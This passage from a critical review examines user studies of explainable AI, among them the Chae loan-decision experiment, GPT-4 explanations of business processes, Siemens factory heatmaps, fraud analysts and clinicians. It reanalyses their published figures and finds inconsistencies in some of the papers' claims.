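No task required participants to decide what to do about a case, and the scoring could reward a misreading. One question was how much a certain type of closure influences "the cost of the process". The expected answer was a SHAP value, which measures influence on the predicted cost, not the actual cost. Galanti and colleagues make the same mistake when they write that the total cost falls by 2.12 euros if the bank itself asks for the closure. In the same chart, having just reworked a file after an error lowers the predicted cost by an average of 2.99 euros. That is not a reason for the bank to make more errors, and the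 2.12 euros is no better a basis for advice.

The tool scored 2.83 overall on the usability questionnaire, where lower is better, almost the same as the published average of 2.82 for other systems. Galanti and colleagues report that the scores for all three parts of the questionnaire were within the normal range, but the interface score of 2.82 is above the range they give for it, 2.28 to 2.71. With only 20 participants, this difference could easily be chance. On the other questionnaire, the tool scored well for efficiency and slightly below average for ease of learning.

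The study had no group that saw the predictions without the explanations, so the results can't show whether the explanations helped anyone. They do show that people with some training in process mining can find most of what is on the screen after a short introduction. In the interviews by Rizzi and colleagues, too, experts sometimes gave the expected answer without understanding the plot.

Expert approval is also the main evidence for VisInter4PPM, which presents process predictions visually for analysts. *Interpreting business process case outcome prediction with XAI* reports that experts confirmed its usefulness over two rounds of design, and *Interpretability in Predictive Process Monitoring Using Process Models* describes an evaluation based on interviews with experts in business process management. These experts can judge whether the tool suits an analyst's work, but their approval is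 weak evidence that a clerk could use it.

### Deciding about four loans

Chae and colleagues went further and measured decisions. Their 179 participants were master's students in business and IT, PhD researchers in process mining, and people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Of all the participants, 107 had never worked with process mining. The researchers excluded another 43 people who left the survey incomplete or finished it in under five minutes.

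Each participant saw the same four loan applications with the model's predictions, two right and two wrong. They decided whether to accept or reject each application, then saw an explanation and decided again. One third received feature attributions from LIME, one third rules, and one third counterfactuals. Half were told that the AI was 96% accurate and half that it was 63% accurate, which made six groups of about 30. Every group saw predictions from the same model, which was actually 85% accurate. Chae and colleagues had considered training a better and a worse model, but the two models' explanations differed too much for a fair comparison.

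The table gives the average change after the explanation. Correct decisions and agreement with the AI are out of four, and confidence is on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Agreement with the AI | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | +0.20 (p = 0.096) | −0.27 (p = 0.025) | +0.07 (p = 0.396) |
| Rule | +0.05 (p = 0.689) | +0.05 (p = 0.717) | +0.13 (p = 0.135) |
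| Counterfactual | +0.31 (p = 0.002) | +0.09 (p = 0.497) | −0.09 (p = 0.218) |

Only two of the nine changes were statistically significant: people made more correct decisions after seeing counterfactuals and agreed less with the AI after seeing attributions. No explanation reliably changed their confidence. Chae and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals also improved agreement, but their test does not support this.

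Participants were most satisfied with the rules and least satisfied with the counterfactuals. A bank that had asked only about satisfaction would have chosen the rules, even though they hardly changed participants' decisions.

Chae and colleagues did not show that counterfactuals work better than attributions. They compared each group's decisions before and after the explanation, but did not test the three styles against one another. The gain from counterfactuals was larger by about a tenth of a decision, a difference that chance could easily explain. The study also had no group that reconsidered its decisions without an explanation. The group given rules is a rough substitute, and it barely improved, so a second look alone probably does little.

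#### Which predictions did people stop following?

Less agreement with the AI sounds like a failure, but that depends on which predictions people rejected. The published averages are enough to work this out. Following a right prediction adds one to both agreement and correct decisions. Each wrong prediction adds one to either agreement or correct decisions, depending on whether the person follows it. With two right and two wrong predictions, therefore:

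right predictions followed = (agreement + correct decisions − 2) ÷ 2

wrong predictions followed = agreement − right predictions followed

Before seeing attributions, people agreed with 3.30 of the four predictions and made 2.13 correct decisions. They therefore followed (3.30 + 2.13 − 2) ÷ 2 = 1.72 of the two right predictions and 1.58 of the two wrong ones. As percentages, the results are:

| Explanation | Right predictions followed, before and after | Wrong predictions followed, before and after |
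|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 86%, 84% | 79%, 68% |
| Rule | 89%, 91% | 72%, 72% |

After seeing attributions, people mostly stopped following wrong predictions, which is what a bank would want. The resulting gain in correct decisions could be due to chance, so the evidence is thin, but the fall in agreement with the predictions is no reason to reject attributions.

For counterfactuals, the same calculation gives an impossible result. In the group told that the AI was 63% accurate, people on average agreed with 3.48 predictions and made 2.84 correct decisions after the explanation. By the formula, they followed an average of 2.16 correct predictions, but there were only 2 to follow. The published scoring, averages or description of the cases must therefore contain an error. This group supplied about 14 of the 18 extra correct decisions behind the study's strongest result. Chae and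 colleagues have published their survey and analysis code, which may help someone find the error. Until then, the benefit of counterfactuals is best treated as unconfirmed.

#### Did a lower stated accuracy make people more careful?

Before seeing any explanation, people who believed the AI was 63% accurate made on average 0.26 more correct decisions than those who believed it was 96% accurate (p = 0.026). Chae and colleagues suggest that the higher figure made people trust the predictions too readily. That should have led them to agree with the AI more often, but both groups agreed with it equally often (p = 0.998).

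Nearly all of the difference comes from the people who were about to see counterfactuals:

| Explanation still to come | Correct decisions, told 96% | Correct decisions, told 63% |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 2.14 | 2.13 |
| Rule | 2.27 | 2.39 |
| Counterfactual | 1.70 | 2.39 |

No participant had seen an explanation yet, so the three rows should differ only by chance. Without the last row, the difference shrinks from 0.26 to about 0.05. The difference is more likely due to an unlucky division of participants, or to the same error that produced the impossible result, than to the accuracy figure.

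People generally relied on the AI too much. On average, they agreed with more than three of its four predictions, although only two were right. Across all six groups, they averaged 2.18 correct decisions before seeing the explanations and 2.36 after, while random guessing would average 2. Loan officers might do better, or they might find the task stranger than students would because the incomes and credit scores were invented. Chae and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with experts in the field.

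### Explanations written by a language model

Charts and rules take some practice to read, so several researchers have tried using language models to explain processes in ordinary sentences. Fahland and colleagues asked GPT-4 why pizzas arrive late, why some parking fines take so long to process and why loan offers are delayed. These questions are about how a process generally runs, whereas a loan officer wants to know about one application.

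The researchers varied the information that GPT-4 received before it answered. It could include the order of the steps, the importance of various features, and causal links, meaning which steps have to wait for which others. Causal links might matter in the parking fines example, where an officer who finds a dangerously parked car submits a longer form and then calls a tow truck. The log always shows the form first, so a reader might blame the form for a late truck, but the call does not depend on the form.

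#### How the rating scale was built

Fahland and colleagues found no agreed way to rate explanations, so they made their own scale in four steps:

1. From earlier research, they chose six qualities. Completeness, soundness and causability (whether the explanation gives reasons) together make up perceived fidelity. Clarity, compactness and comprehensibility make up perceived interpretability. They added curiosity about the problem and trust in the language model, because either could affect the ratings.
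2. They wrote five statements for each of these eight categories, 40 in all.
3. Fifteen judges, five in each of three rounds, sorted the statements into the categories. After each round, the researchers reworded statements that the judges had often put in the wrong place.
4. They kept the best three statements for each category. Participants rated these 24 statements from 1 to 7.

This questionnaire was developed more carefully than most in the field, and people answered the statements within each of its two main groups fairly consistently (Cronbach's alpha was 0.81 and 0.80). Its two weakest parts both belong to interpretability. Judges put the statements about comprehensibility in the right category only 47% of the time, and people answered the statements about compactness less consistently (alpha was 0.49).

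"Fidelity" also means something different here than in the computed tests. Fahland and colleagues define it as how faithful the explanation is to the condition it explains, such as a late pizza. A high rating means that readers thought the account of the process was complete and true, whether or not a prediction model was involved.

#### More faithful, but harder to read?

Of the 49 people who completed the survey, 47 were included in the analysis. The 49 were computer science students at Eindhoven University of Technology, employees of IBM Research and members of a Reddit forum for survey participants. For each process, participants saw a question, a correct answer written by the researchers and one of two explanations by GPT-4, which they rated against the correct answer.

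| Process | Information added | Perceived fidelity, without and with it | Perceived interpretability, without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza delivery | Order of steps | 3.86, 4.44 (p = 0.12) | 4.16, 3.98 (p = 0.51) |
| Parking fines | Causal links | 3.23, 3.71 (p = 0.107) | 3.63, 2.56 (p < 0.001) |
| Loan approval | Causal links | 3.62, 4.05 (p = 0.16) | 3.25, 3.31 (p = 0.81) |

Fahland and colleagues conclude that the extra information makes explanations seem more faithful but harder to interpret. In the direct comparisons, only the loss of interpretability for the parking-fine process is statistically significant. They report significant effects on both qualities for all three processes once they account for trust and curiosity. But the tests they cite are for the whole statistical model, including trust and curiosity, so a significant result doesn't show that the extra information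 had any effect. Trust alone was closely related to the ratings, and people who trusted the language model more tended to rate its explanations higher.

The gain in perceived fidelity may still be real. It was between 0.4 and 0.6 points for all three processes. The people who received the fuller version for pizzas and loans received the shorter one for parking fines, so a group of unusually generous raters can't explain a gain in all three.

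Almost all the evidence for a loss of interpretability comes from the parking fines, and the paper is inconsistent about which group saw causal links there. The group named in its overview of the experiment is not the one named in its description of the procedure. The table here follows the overview, which fits the paper's conclusions. If the description of the procedure is correct instead, readers judged the explanation of parking fines easier to interpret but less faithful when it included causal links, the reverse of the reported trade-off.

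If the loss is real, shorter explanations may reduce it. Fahland and colleagues did not limit the length of the explanations. They suggest telling the language model to use two or three sentences without leaving out important details, but they did not test this.

The researchers, who are experts in business processes, checked themselves whether the explanations were correct. They acknowledge that a panel of other experts or a computed measure would have been more rigorous. Checking the explanations and printing the correct answer beside them kept errors from distorting the ratings, but it also meant that participants did not face the main danger of using a language model. A loan officer has no correct answer to compare with, and may find it hard to recognise a fluent false explanation, like the one Kubrak's chat assistant gave for an alarm that never happened.

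#### Later studies

Some newer work on language models uses no human readers. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Process Explanations under Progressive Behavioral-Input Reduction*, van Oerle, Bemthuis and Bukhsh (2025) tested how much of an event log a language model needs to explain a process. They had Llama 3.3 describe simulated factory processes, find their bottlenecks and suggest improvements, and a second copy of the model scored each explanation from 1 to 10. Average scores rose from below 5 for the smallest samples to about 7.95 for full logs, and explanations from a sample of 100,000 events scored nearly as high as those from the full log of roughly 300,000.

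These scores are useful for comparing versions of an explanation, and van Oerle and colleagues claim no more than that. But both copies of the model worked from a diagram of the process. Such diagrams usually show the order of the steps but not the waiting times, so the second copy may have had no way to check whether a supposed bottleneck caused delays. The researchers plan a small study in which experts think aloud and score the explanations themselves.

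Van Oerle and colleagues also summarise two earlier studies with people. In a study by Lashkevich and colleagues, a language model suggested ways to reduce waiting times, and its suggestions were more relevant and easier to act on when its instructions included a catalogue of known improvements. According to van Oerle and colleagues, the chat tool in Kubrak's study helped people's understanding but often failed to answer "why" questions or help people judge how far to trust it.

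*From Theory to Practice* (Pfeiffer, Rombach and colleagues, 2025) describes a chat tool for factory production planners, who have to decide whether a predicted schedule is realistic. The tool can give a range with its prediction, such as a cutting time of 8.2 hours plus or minus 1.1, and planners can ask what would happen if something changed. These planners are much closer to the work than students are. But the paper reports only that early experiments suggest greater trust among experts, without giving the number of participants or any scores. It also doesn't say whether the extra trust was justified.

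*Human-Centered Evaluation of an LLM-Based Process Modeling Copilot* (2026) combines a focus group with questionnaires on trust and usability. The participants were experts in process modelling, and the tool turns written descriptions into process diagrams, so the results provide little evidence about explaining a prediction to the person who has to act on it.

### How far were the participants from the work?

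| Study | Who took part | Whom the explanation was for | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galanti and colleagues | 20 students and IT staff who knew process mining | Process analysts and other business users | Reading tasks, difficulty, usability |
| Rizzi and colleagues | 8 people who research and analyse processes | Someone deciding about a patient or a bank customer | Understanding and decisions, in interviews |
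| Chae and colleagues | 179 students, researchers and online participants | Someone deciding on loan applications | Correct decisions, agreement, confidence, satisfaction |
| Fahland and colleagues | 49 students, IBM Research staff and Reddit users | People who use business processes | Ratings of fidelity and interpretability |
| Kubrak | 12 analysts who used the tool, 8 managers who watched it | Analysts and managers | Opinions, and questions put to a chat assistant |
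| van Oerle and colleagues | Nobody | People who analyse processes | Scores from a language model |

The studies by Galanti, Rizzi, Chae, Fahland and their colleagues had 256 participants in all, and the researchers recruited none of them for experience in handling the cases. A few of the online participants may have worked in a bank. Chae and colleagues asked about education and about experience with process mining and explainable AI, but report nothing about experience with lending. The managers of loan officers in Kubrak's study probably knew the most about the work, but they only watched a demonstration.

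The mismatch matters less for Galanti and colleagues than for the others. They intend their explanations for process analysts, and most of their participants had done such analysis at work or studied it, so their results are reasonable evidence about new users of that kind. Chae and colleagues had students act as loan officers, so their results show at most how people without lending experience respond to the explanations.

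A clerk who closes accounts would probably have more trouble than these participants finding the most frequent influencer on the IBM dashboard, but might notice at once that rework should not make a case cheaper. None of the 18 tasks tested whether participants would notice this.

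## Do explanations improve decisions in real work?

Outside process prediction, researchers have tested explanations on people doing their own jobs. Factory workers made far fewer mistakes with an explanation, fraud analysts took longer and decided no better, and doctors usually improved a little or not at all. Most of these experiments also measured decisions made with the prediction alone, to isolate the effect of the explanation.

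### Circuit boards at a Siemens factory

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland. Each had 35 minutes to judge 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which had a defect such as a missing component. All saw a picture of a faultless board and an AI quality score from 0 to 100, and knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect. About half, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap that marked where a defect might be.

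| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Defective boards found | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Time per image | 5.01 seconds | 4.88 seconds |

Workers who saw a heatmap as well as the AI's score had a balanced accuracy 7.7 percentage points higher than workers who saw only the score (p = 0.001), and they took no longer. Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of defective boards rejected and the percentage of faultless boards approved. Both groups saw the same scores, so the gain came from the heatmap. Nobody worked without the AI, so the experiment can't show whether the score itself helped. Workers who had only the score did worse than the AI alone (95.6%).

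The published figures imply that the AI was wrong about only 5 of the 200 boards. Compared with workers who had only the score, workers with the heatmap therefore made on average about ten more correct decisions each by following right predictions, but only about half a decision more by overruling wrong ones. For the boards the AI got wrong, the percentages correspond to 15 mistakes in 110 decisions without the heatmap and 4 in 130 with it. This is decent evidence that the heatmap helped workers catch the AI's mistakes, but its main benefit was that they rejected fewer correct predictions.

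Senoner and colleagues point out that the heatmap did not make the AI's predictions more accurate. But the workers did learn from it where to look. A plain arrow pointing to the same spot might have worked just as well, even though it would explain very little about how the AI calculated the score.

### The same fraud analysts, two experiments

An online shop's fraud model approves low-risk purchases, rejects high-risk ones and leaves the uncertain ones to human analysts. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had three professional analysts review uncertain purchases in three stages. The analysts saw only the purchase details in the first stage, the model's score as well in the second, and in the third also a list of the six features that contributed most to the score. The lists came from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, a similar method for models built from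 decision trees.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and purchases they had not seen before. They made several changes to bring it closer to the analysts' normal work:

- Fraud made up 15% of the purchases, as it really does, instead of 50%.
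- Analysts could pass a suspicious purchase to a senior colleague, as they can at work.
- Each version of the screen had 500 purchases, instead of 200 or 300.
- The main measure was lost revenue, not accuracy.
- Two placebo versions listed either random features or irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

To calculate lost revenue, the researchers assumed that a legitimate $100 purchase is worth $400 to the shop, because the customer may come back. Rejecting it costs $80 on average, since many customers pay another way or return later. Approving a fraudulent $100 purchase costs $300. The measure adds up these losses and divides the total by the revenue perfect decisions would have earned.

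| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, first experiment | Accuracy, second experiment | Lost revenue, second experiment | Seconds per purchase, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 |
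| With random features | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 |
| With irrelevant features | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 |

In the first experiment, the score hurt the analysts' performance, and the explanations seemed to reverse most of that effect. In the second, the score did not hurt performance, and none of the three explanation methods differed significantly from the score alone in accuracy or lost revenue. Placebo explanations gave similar results. The real explanations slowed the analysts down, and the delay was statistically significant for SHAP and TreeInterpreter.

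The contrast is smaller than it looks. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the earlier gain from explanations as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues reported that it was not, so the first experiment did not establish that explanations were better than the score alone. The new measure doesn't explain the change either, because accuracy also did not improve in the second experiment.

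The share of fraud probably matters more. An analyst who approved every purchase would be right 50% of the time in the first experiment and about 85% of the time in the second, so the two accuracy columns are not comparable. Amarasinghe and colleagues also suggest that analysts who were used to less fraud may have judged the artificial mixture badly. Lost revenue is a better measure because it counts a missed fraud almost four times as heavily as rejecting a legitimate purchase of the same size. In the second experiment, LIME had the highest accuracy but also the greatest loss, though both differences could be due to chance.

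The analysts said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 27% to 36% with the real explanations, but they referred just as many purchases to senior colleagues. They rated the information on the screen much lower when the explanations were placebos, yet their decisions hardly changed.

With only three analysts, neither experiment can represent the whole profession. The stages also always came in the same order. In the second experiment, SHAP was the first explanation the analysts saw and the placebos were the last, so part of the delay with SHAP may be due to its novelty. In interviews afterwards, the analysts said the explanations had helped them decide where to look, but they wanted more context, such as how the listed features related to past decisions. They also suggested highlighting the important details in the purchase record itself, which would make the explanation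 work more like the factory heatmap.

### Doctors and a deliberately biased model

One hope is that explanations will help people notice when a model is badly flawed. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They worked on two cases without AI and six with it, and in three of those six the researchers had deliberately biased the model. About half the participants also saw heatmaps showing which areas of the X-ray had influenced the model's prediction.

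*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a University of Michigan news article by Malcom and Smith, describes one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density, so in principle the participants could have noticed the problem.

Without AI, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The normal model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them. The heatmaps' apparent benefit with the biased model, 2.3 points before rounding, could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. Even a 7.2-point benefit would offset less than two-thirds of the 11.3-point drop.

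A heatmap over the bones shows that the model relied on an odd part of the image. To benefit from this, a doctor has to realise that the model is using signs of age as a shortcut, ignore its prediction and still find the right diagnosis. Jabbour says in the article that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means.

### More recent results from medicine

Newer experiments with doctors generally report gains, but these are modest or hard to attribute to the explanation. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) asked 76 dermatologists to tell melanomas from harmless moles. The AI named a feature that dermatologists look for and marked it on the image. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases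 each. Some worked alone, while others received GPT-4's diagnosis, its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons.

The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a third experiment, in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans, first without AI, then with a prediction, then with a prediction and a heatmap. Senoner and colleagues also repeated their factory experiment with 113 radiologists, who looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays.

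| Participants and task | Prediction alone | Prediction and explanation | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 radiologists, lung lesions | 79.1% | 83.8% | +4.7 (p = 0.01) |
| 76 dermatologists, melanoma | 79.9% | 82.7% | +2.8 (p = 0.013) |
| 35 neurosurgeons, brain scans | 87.7% | 88.5% | +0.8 (not significant) |
| 101 radiologists, mixed cases, step-by-step reasoning | 5.0 points above no AI | 12.2 points above no AI | +7.2 (p = 0.040) |

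The neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time without AI, so the prediction accounted for 5.2 of the 6 points they gained in all.

The dermatologists all saw the images without explanations before seeing them with explanations, so some of their gain may come from a second look, although Chanda and colleagues cite evidence that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. The average gain was less than half an image out of 16. Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did the same, and years of experience made no clear difference.

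Step-by-step reasoning produced the largest gain among the radiologists, but GPT-4 was also right more often when it had to reason (about 80% of cases) than when it gave only a diagnosis (75%). Spitzer and colleagues therefore separately analysed the cases in which its diagnoses and explanations were equally right or wrong in every version. In these cases, the radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with the reasoning and 89.6% without it, and the reasoning no longer had a significant effect. However, this analysis excluded some cases in which help could have mattered most. In another analysis, which adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, the radiologists still did better with the reasoning (p = 0.016), so a benefit is possible but not well established.

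Weak designs are common in this field. The systematic review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, and one of those eight tested non-experts.

### Control rooms and hospital wards

Forecasting in process plants is closer to process prediction, because the model forecasts how something already under way will develop. In *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested explanations with 14 control room operators from mining and paper pulp plants. The operators saw a dashboard with a forecast of an important process value and the sensors that had influenced the forecast. The researchers then hid a new forecast and asked the operators to predict it from the explanations.

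Only 4 of the 13 operators counted in this result used the explanations. The others checked their usual sensors and predicted where the process was heading, as they do at work. The researchers discovered only after repeated questions that some of those sensors were missing from the dashboard. A score computed from the model could not have revealed this problem. But the study had no comparison group and didn't measure operating decisions, so it can't show whether explanations would help operators run a plant.

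Even an explanation that operators understand may not help them act. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of research on factory work, argues that methods such as SHAP and LIME rarely give floor operators anything they can act on. The survey describes a system that monitors workers' fatigue and identifies chest movement and maximum heart rate as the main predictors. The system's dashboard shows a fatigue score but doesn't turn it into an instruction, such as to move a particular worker to another workstation.

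In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people who plan shifts at a hospital and four nurses to consider suggested changes to nurses' shifts. Each participant accepted or declined six suggestions with explanations and six without. A typical explanation was "reduction of overstaffing". On average, participants accepted 4.50 of the six suggestions with explanations and 4.44 of the six without, and they were equally confident in both cases.

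Eye tracking did show that with explanations, participants spent a smaller share of their viewing time on the shift plan (a median of 63.5%, versus 71.2% without) and a larger share on the advice (23.7% versus 18.8%). Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that explanations reduced the need to check the plan, but participants may instead have checked less than they should have. The study didn't record whether accepting each suggestion was right, so the results fit both interpretations.

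The same participants saw forecasts of staffing needs and absences with a shaded band for uncertainty. They often misread the band, and their average confidence fell from 5.00 to 3.94 out of 7. Lower confidence can be reasonable when a forecast is uncertain, but it is less useful if the reader can't tell which days are uncertain.

Field deployments are harder to interpret. Rollwagen and colleagues describe one by Shia and colleagues, in which 156 nurses used a scheduling system with SHAP explanations of predicted workload. Scheduling took much less time and produced fewer errors, and nurses who engaged more with the explanations were more satisfied. But the system also wrote the schedules, so we can't tell from these results how much the explanations contributed.

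### What makes a prediction checkable?

Factory workers could look at the spot marked on the heatmap, compare it with the picture of a faultless board and tell whether a component was missing. A fraud analyst who reads that a billing detail raised the score can confirm the detail, but that doesn't show whether the purchase is fraudulent. Both explanations can describe the model accurately, but only the heatmap points to direct evidence of whether the prediction is right.

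Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with crowd workers who knew nothing about circuit boards. The heatmap raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, almost as much as the factory workers' 7.7. So most of the benefit seems to come from having something visible to check, and job knowledge added at most a little. This may differ when the evidence is harder to read. A lung lesion can be small and ambiguous, and the radiologists overruled only about half of the AI's wrong predictions.

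Workers can also check a prediction against facts that aren't in the model's data, but the fraud analysts had few of these. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model had picked up the same signals in the data as the analysts, so they learned nothing new from its explanations. A senior analyst who phones the customer can learn something that wasn't available to the model or the first analyst. The plant operators had useful knowledge too, but the dashboard left out the sensors they needed to apply it.

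An explanation can even draw people's attention away from what they know and the model doesn't. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), 752 people recruited online screened job candidates with advice from a language model that lacked one relevant piece of information. Seeing the model's reasoning made them trust it more and make less use of what only they knew. They weren't professional recruiters, but a loan officer reading a convincing list of reasons could easily forget that the customer had said on the phone that they no longer needed the loan.

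Checking also has to fit into the time available. The factory workers needed about five seconds per image with or without the heatmap, because a glance was enough. In the second fraud experiment, the real explanations added between 6 and 16 seconds per purchase and did not measurably reduce losses. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found that clinicians sometimes relied too much on AI when explanations were very reassuring or time was short. None of the experiments with professionals described here gave one group more time than another, so the evidence that time pressure matters is weaker than the evidence for visible checks.

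### Better judgement or more agreement?

The factory result suggests that explanations help when people can check them. It could also mean that explanations mostly make people agree with the AI, whether it is right or wrong. With explanations, people should follow fewer wrong predictions if they are checking, and more if they are simply persuaded.

| | Right predictions followed, without and with heatmap | Wrong predictions followed, without and with heatmap |
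|---|---|---|
| Factory workers | 93.5%, 98.6% | 13.6%, 3.1% |
| Radiologists, lung lesions | 72.4%, 82.1% | 42.3%, 49.2% |

With explanations, the factory workers followed more correct predictions and fewer wrong ones, as they would if they were checking the predictions. The radiologists followed more of both. Senoner and colleagues write in their discussion that experts with explanations were more likely to overrule wrong predictions, but this is true only of the factory workers. The radiologists' increase in following wrong predictions may be due to chance, since each radiologist saw only about five wrong predictions and Senoner and colleagues report no significance test for the change.

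More agreement with the AI can still improve the results. The radiologists found the same share of lesions with and without the heatmap (90.4%), but with it they raised about four fewer false alarms each. If they kept following the AI at the same rates, the heatmap would increase the number of correct decisions unless the AI was wrong in more than 58% of cases. A hospital might accept some additional mistakes in exchange for more correct decisions overall, but not if those mistakes were missed cancers.

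In several other experiments, explanations did not increase agreement. The shift planners and nurses accepted almost the same number of suggestions with and without them. Doctors who saw heatmaps from the biased model were, if anything, slightly less misled. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time when they had asked only for a diagnosis. These figures don't support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped doctors correct the AI's errors. The format of an explanation can still matter a great deal, since radiologists given a list of five possible diagnoses followed a wrong first suggestion 80.0% of the time.

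*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that automatically adds new studies, found that AI improved people's performance more when it came with an explanation (p = 0.002). This is evidence that explanations can help, but the comparison is between different experiments, and those with explanations may also have had better AI or easier tasks. The meta-analysis also found that, on average, people working with AI did no better than whichever of the two performed best alone.

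Checkability accounts for more of these results than agreement does, because it can explain both the large gain in the factory and the lack of one in fraud review. But it is also easier to fit to known results, since almost any explanation that failed can be called hard to check. A fairer test would be to have independent workers rate in advance how easily they could check each explanation, then measure whether the ratings predicted which explanations helped people overrule wrong predictions.

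Process predictions would probably get low ratings. Unlike a defect already present on a circuit board, a predicted cancellation hasn't happened yet, so nothing in the loan file can confirm it. The officer can check the file for a missing payslip in seconds if the explanation links to the right page, but has to call the customer to find out whether they still want the loan.
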